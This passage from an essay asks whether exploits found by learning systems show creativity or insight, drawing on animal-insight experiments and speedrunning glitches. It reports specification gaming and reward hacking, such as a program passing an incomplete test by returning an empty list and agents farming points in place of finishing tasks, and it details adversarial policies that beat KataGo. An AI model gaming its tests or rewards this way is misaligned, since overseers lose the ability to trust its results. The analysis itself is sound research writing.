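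Helliwell also doubts that a truly mechanical search could do without understanding, because anyone who works through a set of combinations must understand either the options and the reasons for testing them or what would count as success. This is convincing for a human experimenter. But a program can try combinations against a test that somebody else wrote, and then the understanding may belong entirely to whoever wrote the test. GenProg worked this way, and its test was incomplete.

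Gaut has a clearer example from chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by examining vastly more positions than any person could. Gaut calls this "the epitome of an uncreative way to play chess" and says that Kasparov played creatively without that ability. Helliwell finds it harder to rule out AlphaGo as creative. AlphaGo also searches, but it leaves most of the possibilities unexamined because one neural network proposes promising moves and another evaluates positions. Lee Sedol thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw Move 37.

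Whether the three test cases count as creative depends heavily on the condition about understanding or skill. Gaut thinks computers cannot meet it, based on John Searle's argument that a computer can run a program for handling Chinese symbols without understanding any Chinese. If Searle is right, no program's exploit could show understanding, however the program behaved. Searle's argument has been controversial since 1980, and one common reply is that the whole system might understand Chinese even if no part of it does.

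Helliwell suggests avoiding this dispute by requiring only skill, since Gaut himself sometimes writes "understanding or skill". Gaut describes a skill as an accomplishment that not everyone has and that people can learn and practise. Great athletes often make poor coaches, which suggests that people can have a skill they can't explain. The boat fits this version surprisingly well, because it learned to circle through long practice and nobody gave it a rule for doing so. The empty list took no practice, and GenProg was no better at passing tests the next time it started from scratch.

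Thompson's circuit is an intermediate case. His algorithm learned nothing, because a new run would also have started from random strings. But the evolved population adapted to another part of the chip far faster than it had originally evolved. If the population counts as the learner, it had kept something that resembles a skill.

Gaut's last condition, evaluation, is easier to meet than it may seem. Helliwell accepts that an image generator evaluates its own work if a second network inside the system scores its pictures and the generator uses the scores to improve. A fitness function scores an evolutionary algorithm's candidates in much the same way. Thompson's algorithm always kept its best circuit, so it didn't spoil its best work as the chimpanzee did. The condition about purpose is harder to meet. A trained boat doesn't circle by luck, but the purpose arguably belongs to whoever chose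 the reward, and that person wanted the boat to race.

Adrian Currie and Derek Turner, whose 2023 paper Helliwell discusses, would go further and credit evolution itself with flair. They require only that a process use the kinds of creativity Boden describes, be sensitive to its context, be spontaneous and prompt further inquiry. Such a process deserves no praise, but they think little is lost by giving up praise. There is a strong case that the circuit meets these conditions, because it led Thompson and Layzell to investigate it for years. The empty list also prompted further work, since it led somebody to write a better test.

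Philosophers who look at the process don't all draw the same conclusion from a lack of foresight. Maria Kronfeldner argues that creativity requires spontaneity, because anyone who could fully foresee a creative idea would already have it. Gaut agrees that a creator can't follow an exact plan. Evolutionary algorithms have no foresight, so they fully meet this requirement but fail the requirement of understanding.

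Novitz adds a condition about value, which excludes most exploits for a different reason. In 1999 he required that creative acts be intended to have real value for some people and have the potential to do so. He later argued that deliberately harmful acts are destructive and so cannot be creative. Livingston replies that one can create an instrument of torture without destroying anything, and that if the torturer's own enjoyment counts as real value, the condition excludes almost nothing. The reply works against Novitz's claim about harm, but it is a weaker argument for counting the empty list as creative, because nobody intended the list to be of use to anyone.

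### The verdicts

Some entries in this table depend on a choice that the definition leaves open, and the left-hand column states which choice applies.

| Definition | Boat's loop | Evolved circuit | Empty list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and effective, judged by the score | Creative | Creative | Creative |
| Original and effective, judged by what the designers wanted | Not creative | Creative | Not creative |
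| Boden, with the score as value | Exploratory | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Wiggins, with the designers' membership rules | Aberration | Exploratory | Aberration |
| Simonton, with the score as utility | High when first found | High | High |
| Gaut, requiring understanding | Not creative | Not creative | Not creative |
| Gaut, accepting skill instead | Arguably creative | Arguably creative | Not creative |

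Whether the boat and the empty list count as creative depends mostly on whose goal is used to judge them. The circuit's status doesn't, because it achieved Thompson's goal as well as a high score, so it better shows where the two readings disagree. Neither side disputes that the circuit was new and worked, or that the search had no knowledge of why it worked. That lack of knowledge raises the circuit's score under Simonton's formula but disqualifies it under Gaut's requirement of understanding. Calling the circuit creative means accepting that something can be creative however little its maker knew about why it would work, which supporters of the search reading have to deny.

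## How to tell insight from a lucky hit

An exploit alone does not show whether the system that found it understood it. Understanding here means a usable grasp of why the exploit works, whether or not the system feels anything when it finds one. Anyone who claims that a system understood an exploit needs tests that the system could fail.

### Five tests

A test of understanding is informative only if a system without understanding would probably fail it. Let the odds be the probability that a system understands, divided by the probability that it does not. Then

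odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | understands) / P(pass | does not understand).

If a system without understanding would pass a test half the time, a pass can at most double the odds that the system being tested has understanding. A pass can multiply those odds by up to 100 if a system without understanding would pass only once in a hundred times.

The simplest test is to count the trials before success. If blind sampling succeeds with probability p on each trial, its chance of at least one success in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01 and n = 3, that is about 3 percent, so a system that succeeds within three trials probably used something better than blind sampling. But if a hundred research groups each ran three blind trials, the chance of at least one lucky hit would be about 95 percent, and the lucky group would be the one with a success to report. The count also depends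 on whether it includes earlier trials during training or, for an animal, during evolution.

Another test is to ask for a prediction before the system acts. GenProg, which evolved the program that returned an empty list, made no predictions, so it fails. The hypothetical boat with two stored estimates does better, but its estimate for circling only records earlier laps. A correct prediction is much better evidence of insight when the system has never tried the behaviour.

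An experimenter can also change the details of the task. A boat that understood its loop would keep circling if the targets changed colour, and would stop if they no longer reappeared. It would have to do this without further training, because a learner can adapt to almost anything with enough new trials. This test of transfer can mislead, because a system may carry over a habit when two situations look alike, and a system that understands the exploit may lack the skill to use it under new conditions.

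Most of the systems so far cannot explain anything, so they can't be tested by asking for an explanation, even though that seems more direct. Thompson and Layzell had to work out for themselves how the evolved circuit told its tones apart. The test also misses skills that can't be put into words. And a system can pass it with a fluent account that it copied from people or made up afterwards, which matters most when language models report on their own exploits.

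The last test is whether the system recognises that nobody intended the exploit. This takes some understanding of the designers' purpose as well as the mechanism. A new employee may understand exactly why a workaround for a form works without realising that anyone minds. Conversely, a program might treat a file named "answers" as off limits because of its name, without understanding how the scoring works.

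### Chimpanzees and pigeons

Psychologists faced this problem before anyone had to judge a computer program. In 1917 Wolfgang Köhler reported how chimpanzees solved a series of puzzles. *'Insight' in the pigeon* (Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues, 1984) describes one of them. Köhler placed a banana out of reach in the corner of a room and a small wooden crate about 2.5 metres from the spot beneath it. All six chimpanzees jumped for the banana and failed. One paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved the crate to within half a metre of the spot, sprang up and tore the banana down. Köhler took the sudden start and smooth course of such solutions as signs of insight rather than trial and error.

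The chimpanzee does well when judged by the number of trials. But Cook and Fowler (2013) point out in *"Insight" in pigeons* that little was known about what Köhler's animals had done with boxes before. Without that history, nobody could estimate how well an animal with no insight would have done.

Epstein's group at Harvard repeated the puzzle with pigeons whose relevant history they controlled. Pigeons do not normally push objects towards targets or climb on one object to reach another. The researchers rewarded the birds for pushing a small box towards a green spot, which they moved around the edge of the cage. They then withheld rewards for pushing when the spot was absent, until the birds stopped pushing without it. Separately, they fixed the box in place and taught the birds to climb onto it and peck a toy banana overhead. They also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until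 the bird stopped jumping or flying at it. They never rewarded a bird for pushing the box when the banana was present.

In the test, the banana hung 41 centimetres above the floor, the box stood elsewhere, and there was no green spot. Testing other birds that had only part of the training showed what each part contributed.

| Training | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards the spot, climbing and pecking, no more jumping | 4 | All solved it, three of them in under two minutes and one after 24 minutes, 20 of them under bright filming lights |
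| The same, but still jumping | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana, then solved it after about 7 minutes |
| Aimless pushing, climbing and pecking | 2 | Pushed the box over much of the floor; one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking only | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking only | 2 | Failed, although the box was already under the banana |

The three quick birds behaved much like Köhler's chimpanzee. Each stretched towards the banana, looked back and forth between it and the box, and then rather suddenly began to push the box in the right direction. The bird stopped pushing when the box was under the banana, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana. People who watched the recordings readily credited the birds with human thoughts and emotions.

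The bird that needed 14 minutes is a good example of a lucky hit. It pushed the box around until the box happened to be in the right place, then climbed and pecked. Someone who saw only the last few seconds could easily have mistaken this for a solution like the others.

Epstein and colleagues explained the pigeon's behaviour without appealing to insight. At first, the sight of the banana and the sight of the box prompted competing behaviours, which looked like confusion. The bird soon stopped reaching for the banana, because reaching was no longer rewarded in training, and turned to pushing the box. Once the box was under the banana, the bird was in the situation where it had learned to climb. In *Pigeons, Canaries and Problem Solving*, Epstein (1984) maintained that the performances met all the traditional criteria of insight. In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior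 in a Pigeon*, Epstein (1987) reports that a later pigeon combined four separately trained behaviours, opening a door to get at the box before pushing it.

The experiment showed that a sudden, smooth and correct solution is weak evidence of insight if nobody knows the animal's history, because ordinary learning may produce the same signs. It did not prove that chimpanzees lack insight, since a person who solves a new problem also combines old skills. The explanation was also incomplete at the most interesting step. Epstein and colleagues admitted that it was unclear why the birds pushed the box towards the banana and not somewhere else.

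Cook and Fowler tested whether the birds understood what the box was for. They first repeated the original result with two pigeons, which solved the problem in 128 and 166 seconds. One of them had pushed the box around for 20 minutes in an earlier failed attempt, and succeeded only after the researchers stopped rewarding it for pushes when the target spot was absent. They then trained one of these birds and a new one to push two blue boxes. One box had a flat top, and the other had a funnel and blunt metal spikes that made it nearly impossible to stand on. A bird that understood why it needed a box should have chosen the flat one.

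Neither bird did so reliably. The first moved both boxes about in two tests and never reached the banana. The second reached it in all three of its tests, but in one it pushed the useless spiked box 302 centimetres and the flat one only 183. With the flat box alone, it reached the banana in 24 seconds. It could tell the boxes apart, because it quickly learned to push only the spiked one when that earned food.

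This is a much better test than the original, because a bird that only chains learned behaviours should push both boxes, and the birds did roughly that. But the evidence comes from very few birds. They had also practised standing on other boxes, not on the blue ones, so a bird might have understood that a box under the banana helps without realising that spikes would stop it from standing on the box.

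Other famous cases of animal insight may also have simpler explanations. Ravens can pull up food on a long string by repeatedly pulling and stepping on the slack. One did so almost at once, repeating the six-step sequence without an error. *Animal Cognition* (2013), an article subtitled "An End to Insight?", suggests that such birds may rely on immediate visual feedback instead of planning. If each pull visibly brings the food closer, the bird gets a graded score, like the one from the display that counted correct switches. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch food, with hardly any experience of such material, but researchers later found that wild crows of her species also make hooked tools.

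### AlphaGo's search as insight

In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, Halina (2021) applies the standards of animal research to AlphaGo, the program that played Move 37. Researchers who study insight in animals look mainly for two capacities. One is the ability to simulate an action before taking it, which Halina calls mental scenario building. The other is domain-general understanding, such as knowing that rigid things can support weight, whatever their usual purpose.

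Halina argues that AlphaGo has the first capacity. Before each move, it builds a tree of possible continuations:

1. It follows a path through the tree, favouring moves that one neural network rates as likely and moves that it has seldom examined.
2. It adds a new position at the end of the path.
3. It evaluates the position with a second network and a quick simulated game played to the end.
4. It uses the result to update every move on the path.

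After many rounds of search, AlphaGo plays the move it has examined most often. It can examine a move without playing it, and its preference for seldom-examined moves takes the search beyond what worked in training. It can therefore judge a move it has never played in a comparable game. By this argument, AlphaGo passes the test of predicting an action's result before trying it, which a boat with two stored numbers cannot do.

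Halina does not think AlphaGo has the second capacity, because its knowledge applies only to standard Go. Human players can adapt to Tibetan Go, which gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners, but AlphaGo cannot. Halina concludes that AlphaGo lacks the kind of insight animals have but is still creative, partly because it never learned proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat".

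One objection to crediting AlphaGo with insight is that it tries out a great many moves inside the program, and many psychologists define insight as a solution that appears without trial and error. This objection is not decisive, because the advantage of planning is that imagined mistakes do little harm. A better objection is that programmers gave AlphaGo the rules, so its imagined games follow exactly the same rules as real ones, whereas a raven that imagines pulling a string has to have learned how strings behave.

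Halina's own limit is also open to question. People can play Tibetan Go because somebody tells them about the corners, but AlphaGo has no input for this information. Its failure may show a lack of information more than a lack of understanding. A fairer test would look for positions in standard Go that a good player ought to understand, as later work on adversarial programs did.

Halina borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea of creatures that test hypotheses internally before acting. Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" suggests a third position between the creativity and search readings. He took the idea from Darwin and Turing. Natural selection produces wings without understanding flight, and a calculating machine adds without understanding numbers. Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is built from such competences.

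On this view, an exploit can be a real achievement even if the system doesn't understand it. This fits the pigeons, which were competent with one box but apparently didn't comprehend what it was for. We also don't have to choose between calling an exploit genius and calling it luck. But we can't use the phrase to predict where a competence will end. Nobody could have deduced from it that a second box would disrupt the birds' performance, so experimenters still need tests like transfer.

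### From an exploit to general ability

An impressive exploit may suggest that a system is broadly capable. Spelled out, the inference is:

1. The system found a solution that its designers had not foreseen.
2. Finding an unforeseen solution takes general problem-solving ability.
3. So the system has general problem-solving ability.

The second premise looks doubtful because "unforeseen" describes the designers' expectations, not the system. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) provide an unusually clear test of it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. (This is a different group from the one that built BenchJack.) They trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Since they wanted wins by any legal means, the results are not specification gaming in the strict sense, but they do show how much general skill it takes to find a weakness that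 nobody had noticed.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The Go program KataGo combines neural networks with a tree search much like AlphaGo's. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of continuations KataGo examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

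The attacking program, called the adversary, started from random play and learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its own search, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first successful adversary needed only 0.13 percent of the computation that had gone into KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the computer rules, a few leftover enemy stones were enough to cancel KataGo's large territory. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, although it was one move from losing by 86.

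Wang and colleagues blocked this attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. When they repeated the training, they got a different attack. The new adversary lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99 percent confidence until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. This adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72 percent of 50 games.

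The same adversary is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public server it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage there because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of those opponents would have helped much.

So the second premise is false, at least for the trained player, which did not need general ability at Go, let alone at solving problems. The weakness was also not easy for capable people to find. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

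A defender of the inference could fairly attribute the ability to the training procedure, which can also learn chess and other games. But then the exploit is evidence about the procedure and the computation behind it, and only weak evidence of what the finished player can do elsewhere. The ring attack took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, all of it aimed at one opponent. Some learning was necessary, because simple scripted attacks, such as playing at random around the edge, hardly ever beat the version of KataGo that could not pass early. A more accurate premise is that finding an exploit takes either broad ability or enough trials directed at one target.

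### What people learned from the attack

The adversaries had mixed results on the five tests. They needed a huge number of games, and neither could explain anything. The passing adversary predicted its win rate very accurately, at 98.6 percent against an actual 98.8 percent, but it had already played many similar games. The ring adversary transferred poorly to two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo without further training. Even those rates are remarkable for a beginner, because the best human players almost never beat these programs.

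Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against a KataGo program, the strongest available on the server. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

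Pelrine could state the plan, apply it to new opponents and explain why it worked, which is good evidence that he understood it. Comparing him with the adversary is not quite fair, because the plan also requires holding enough of the rest of the board, and Pelrine is a far better player. Still, the program found the exploit and a person came to understand it, so finding an exploit does not require any understanding of it.

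### Repeated repairs

The fix that KataGo's developers tried was also a test of transfer. From December 2022, they started a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it started winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. They alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and they also trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was to blame.

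| Defended program | Win rate of a newly trained ring attack | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences helped somewhat. The attack on the December 2023 version won only 27 percent of games at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary. Another new attack on the program from the nine rounds won 81 percent at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. But the December 2023 version also had an unrelated weakness. It gave away two stones for no reason, and an adversary that exploited this won 91 percent of games at 512 visits.

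Tseng and colleagues report that the ring attacks differ in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and find all the versions about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle the versions it had trained on but kept losing to new ones. It seems to have learned many particular rings without learning the general idea that a ring can die, which amateurs pick up quickly.

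This weakens Halina's case for insight through search. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. More search did save it in many easier positions, but simulating future moves helps only if the program can evaluate the resulting positions, and KataGo misjudged the rings there too.

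### What one exploit is evidence of

A single exploit proves that the loophole exists and that this system, with its particular training, could reach it. It is only weak evidence about whether the system would find the next one. If we know only that a program eventually found an exploit, a narrow program with enough trials might have found it too. The ratio in the odds formula is then close to 1, and we should hardly change our opinion of the first program's general ability.

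The evidence becomes much stronger if the system finds exploits on its first attempt in several unfamiliar tasks. Suppose, using invented rates, that a broadly capable system would do so half the time and a narrow one 5 percent of the time. Each success then multiplies the odds of broad ability by 10, so three multiply them by 1,000. This assumes the successes are independent, so the tasks must differ enough that one learned trick would not work in all three.

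## Game glitches found by learning agents and by speedrunners

Video games allow a fairly direct comparison between programs and people, because people have hunted for loopholes in them for decades. Speedrunners compete to finish a game as fast as possible and upload videos of their runs as proof. Many of them rely on glitches, bugs or oddities in a game's program. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the community sorts runs into categories. In a "glitchless" run, the player must complete the game largely as its developers intended, while an "Any%" run may reach the ending by any means. In a tool-assisted run, the player composes the button presses in advance, frame by frame, and a program plays them back more precisely than any human could.

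Whether a speedrunner's glitch is a loophole depends on whose goals it is judged by. Skipping nearly all of a game defeats its level designers' purpose, but the rules of an Any% run allow it. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (2025) describes speedrunners as replacing the designer's goals with goals chosen by their own community. Researchers, by contrast, set a learning agent's goal by giving it a score to increase. Runners also disagree about what counts as a glitch, according to *Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021). One example is walking backwards in *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, which runners do for much of the game because the hero moves faster backwards than forwards.

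### Q*bert and other Atari games

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops between the platforms of a pyramid and avoids enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used a simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s to train neural networks to play it and seven other games. Each network had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, received four recent screen images and chose a joystick movement. In every round, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of the current network, let each copy play one game, and moved the network towards the 50 copies that scored best. The researchers did three training runs per game, each taking 10 hours on 400 processors.

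Two of the results on Q*bert were exploits. In the first, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to complete the level. Instead, it waits until an enemy is right beside it and jumps off the platform. The enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life, but the kill earns enough points for a new one, so it can do this over and over. The boat in CoastRunners similarly found a loop that earned more points than finishing the race.

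In the second exploit, the agent completes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game doesn't advance to the next round, the platforms start to blink, and the score climbs to almost a million within the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that they do not know why this happens.

The agent couldn't trigger this bug reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 test games played with the same network but slightly different starts. If the other eight games had each earned a million points, the average would have been about 267,000, close to the 263,242 the researchers report for their best run. The other two runs averaged only 16,673 and 5,137 after the same amount of training, so it seems only one of the three runs found the bug.

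The same algorithm did badly at Enduro, a racing game. Its agent kept the car in the middle of the road and accelerated, occasionally hitting a rival car and bouncing back. Chrabaszcz and colleagues think the search got stuck there because this simple policy already scored far better than random driving. A search for a high score can therefore end in mediocre play instead of a loophole.

Their agent for the game Alien looked more cunning. It picked up an item that made it invincible, went to the place where new enemies appear, and collected points for killing them, but it could not detect when the invincibility ended. An observer who saw only its play before that point might well have thought the agent understood what the item did.

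### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes the OpenAI experiment that produced the best-known game exploits by learning agents. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Both teams could grab objects and lock them in place, but only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move during the first 40 percent of each episode, and nobody earned any reward in that time. At each step after that, the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The agents were not rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

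The agents trained against each other, so each new strategy on one side changed what worked for the other.

| Strategy | Approximate episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" to the forts on top of boxes | 380 million |
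| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected this progression to end with the locked ramps. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box from the ramp, and ride it to the hiders' fort. This worked because an agent moved by applying a force to itself, even when it wasn't touching the ground, so a seeker holding on to the box beneath it moved the box too.

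At one minute per episode, a person would need more than 700 years to play 380 million episodes. When the researchers used much smaller batches of experience in each training update, the agents never got as far as locking the ramps.

Packt Hub lists several other tricks. Some hiders exploited the simulation of contact between objects to push the ramps out of the play area. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders ran away with a box forever, unless the researchers penalised them for leaving. In the final version, an agent that strayed too far lost 10 points.

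Baker and colleagues' main result is a sequence of six stages of increasingly sophisticated strategy, and box surfing is the fifth. But in their discussion, they also list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should prevent. The seekers found the hiders, so they succeeded by the rules of hide-and-seek. Whether surfing is a loophole or an innovation depends on whether the researchers wanted good play in this simulation or behaviour that would make sense in the real world, and they seem to have wanted both.

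### Murphy's Nintendo player

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) presents a program that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games without needing millions of practice runs. The paper appeared at SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, with a note that the work was entirely real.

The program ignores the picture and uses only the 2,048 bytes of the console's memory. It starts with a short recording of Murphy playing and finds numbers in memory that tend to go up, such as the score or Mario's position. It also combines numbers into ordered groups. If w is the world and l is the level within it, then

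(w₁, l₁) < (w₂, l₂) if w₁ < w₂, or if w₁ = w₂ and l₁ < l₂.

Going from the fourth level of world 1 to the first level of world 2 therefore counts as progress, even though the level number drops. The program gives more weight to groups that ended the recording much higher than they began, whatever happened in between. It uses the weighted groups as its measure of success.

The program then searches for button presses that raise this measure. Eight buttons allow 256 combinations, and the console reads them 60 times a second, so there are 256⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁴, ways to play one second. Murphy reduces this number by building most inputs from ten-frame pieces of his own recording. The program keeps 40 candidate futures of up to 800 frames each and treats the first ten frames of each as a possible next move. It tries combinations of moves and futures on an emulator, a program that imitates the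 console and can return to any saved state, then commits to the most promising move. Choosing a move, which covers a sixth of a second of play, can require 40 × 40 = 1,600 simulated continuations, and 16 seconds of play can take about an hour to compute.

In Super Mario Bros., the program found a bug in how the game detects that Mario has stomped on an enemy. Mario bounced off one Goomba, a small walking enemy, and hit another from below, which would normally kill him. But the game counts any contact as a stomp if Mario is moving downwards, even when the enemy is above him. He had just started to fall, so he bounced again and reached a platform he would otherwise have missed.

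It also learned to use the pause button. In Bubble Bobble, it paused when all its candidate futures looked bad, waited about a thousand frames until a good one turned up at random, then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy suspects pausing looked like slight progress because some numbers, such as the position in the music, kept rising. In Tetris, the program played worse than random. Placing a piece earns a few points, so it stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed.

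### How people find glitches

Speedrunners use several methods to find glitches, some hardly more sophisticated than those of learning agents. Forward and colleagues mention reverse engineering, which means working out a game's code from the finished product, and trying to recreate glitches that others have reported. Some players also keep repeating the same actions in case something goes wrong. In *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker*, players suspected for years that they could get past a certain barrier early. Someone eventually did it by accident, but nobody could repeat it for several more years. Speedrunners don't typically use automated methods from software testing, such as fuzzing with random inputs.

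Forward and colleagues classified 237 glitches that players had found in four Mario games from 1985 to 1996. They attributed 45 percent to problems of time and state, where the game does things in the wrong order or fails to reset something. One of these occurs in Super Mario 64, when a turtle called Koopa the Quick challenges Mario to race to a flagpole. The race begins when Mario comes near, but the clock starts only once he lands on the ground. If he flies past the turtle and travels from cannon to cannon until he lands at the flagpole, he wins in zero seconds. Like the boat in CoastRunners, the player gets an excellent result without racing, but the player has worked out the clock's flaw in advance.

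Another glitch in Super Mario 64 resembles the evolved aircraft brakes that exploited an overflowing number. The game stores Mario's position as a 32-bit number but converts it to a signed 16-bit whole number to check for collisions. A signed 16-bit number only goes from −32,768 to 32,767, and larger values wrap around. A position of 65,636 becomes 65,636 − 65,536 = 100, so Mario can stand far outside the level as if he were inside it. Players call these places parallel universes. In runs that aim to use as few button presses as possible, players can spend 12 hours building up the speed to reach one. The algorithm that evolved the brakes found its overflow almost at once because enormous forces scored perfectly, but a player gets no such reward while building up speed and needs to know in advance why it will help.

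### Writing instructions with turtle shells

The fastest runs of Super Mario World (1990) reach the closing credits without completing a single level. freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015) outlines how an early version worked:

1. The player uses the shells of Koopas, the game's turtles, to put particular values into a table that stores the horizontal positions of objects.
2. Mario's dinosaur Yoshi eats an enemy called a Charging Chuck. This glitch makes the console's processor run the numbers in the table as if they were instructions.
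3. These instructions change the number that tells the game what mode it is in from 20, for playing a level, to 28, for a point midway through the credits.

This works because the processor does not distinguish between numbers that describe objects and numbers that are instructions. The number 32, for example, can be a shell's position, but when run as code, it is a command to jump to another part of the program.

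Several people developed the method over several years. According to *Submission #6432* (Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun, 2019), the player Masterjun discovered that Yoshi could eat the Chuck, which is normally immune to his tongue. In *Submission #4156* (2014), Masterjun presented a tool-assisted run that took full control of the game. Jeffw356 was the first to use such a glitch to reach the credits, but only on an emulator. In January 2015, Hackaday's *Reprogramming Super Mario World from Inside* (2015) reported that SethBling had done it by hand on an original console in just under six minutes. Within weeks, someone else had finished in under two minutes.

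*Speedrunner 'Beats' Super Mario World Within A Minute* (Key, 2018) reports that SethBling completed a run of Super Mario World in under a minute in 2018, partly by holding down buttons on four controllers to supply some of the code. The tool-assisted run by Doomsday31415 and colleagues took 41.68 seconds, eight frames (about 0.13 seconds) faster than the previous one.

It would be very hard to find the right positions by chance. Suppose, for simplicity, that four shells must each be in exactly one of 256 positions and that near misses earn nothing. There are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations, and at 45 seconds per attempt a player would need about 6,000 years to try them all. But this is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because an emulator running the game 30 times faster on each of 400 processors could try them all in about six months, provided that somebody had already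 found the other steps.

Better evidence comes from what runners can do with the glitch. In a video described by Kotaku Australia, SethBling shows the game's memory as grey pixels beside the picture and explains what each action changes. Runners can also choose different instructions to get a different result. At a speedrunning event, a tool-assisted demonstration used similar bugs to turn Super Mario World into a version of Super Mario Maker, a 2015 Nintendo game in which players design their own levels. Someone who had only memorised a lucky sequence of movements could not have done this.

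### The upwarp in Super Mario 64

Another Mario glitch happened by chance. A player called DOTA_Teabag was racing through Tick Tock Clock, a level of Super Mario 64, when Mario suddenly jumped straight up to a higher floor. The player had recorded it on video. SiliconANGLE (2015) quotes pannenkoek2012, an expert on the game, who explained that sudden drops are quite common but that the only known way to warp upwards involved a ceiling Mario can hang from, and there was none here. The Escapist reported that pannenkoek2012 tried and failed to recreate the glitch, then offered $1,000 to the first person who could. Dot Esports pointed out that if the glitch was repeatable, players could analyse the code behind it and perhaps use it to save time in other levels.

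A possible explanation was that a single bit in the console's memory had changed. Nintendo Life's *A Rogue Space Particle Could Be Responsible* (2021) gives the stored value of Mario's height before and after the jump. In the usual notation for such values, it went from C5837800 to C4837800. The two differ only in one bit, which belongs to the exponent of the number:

C5837800 = −1.0271 × 2¹² ≈ −4,207

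C4837800 = −1.0271 × 2¹⁰ ≈ −1,052.

The changed bit lowered the exponent by two, which divided the height by four. Because Mario's height was negative, this moved him much higher, and there happened to be a floor there. To test the idea, pannenkoek2012 wrote a script that flipped this bit at the right moment, and Mario jumped to the higher floor.

The test showed that a flipped bit would be enough to cause the jump, but not what flipped it. A popular theory is that a particle from space did, which can happen in computer memory, but a hardware fault might have had the same effect. In a discussion on TASVideos, a site for tool-assisted runs, one player argued that no sequence of button presses could flip the bit. Another noted that the video was so poor that it was mostly impossible to determine the exact inputs or where Mario was when he jumped. Some doubt remains, but the flipped bit explains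 why nobody could repeat the glitch.

The evolutionary algorithm that played Q*bert could hardly have learned from a single bit flip. If a flipped bit had given one of its 798 networks a million points, that network's changes would have had a weight of only about 8 percent in the next version, because the algorithm used the ranking of the scores and not their size. Those changes would have had no further advantage unless the bit flipped again. Players, however, could work out from one unrepeatable event what must have happened in memory, and then test their explanation. They learned that they couldn't use the glitch.

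### Comparing agents and runners

Learning agents and speedrunners seem to differ most clearly in their number of trials. The hide-and-seek agents needed 380 million episodes to discover box surfing, and every thousand rounds of the Q*bert search took about 800,000 games. No runner could practise this much. But runners work as a community, and nobody has counted how often people played Super Mario World in the 23 years or so before Masterjun's run. Each runner also brought experience of other games, of physical objects and sometimes of programming. A fair count would have to include at least some of this play and experience, just as the pigeons' count had to include their training.

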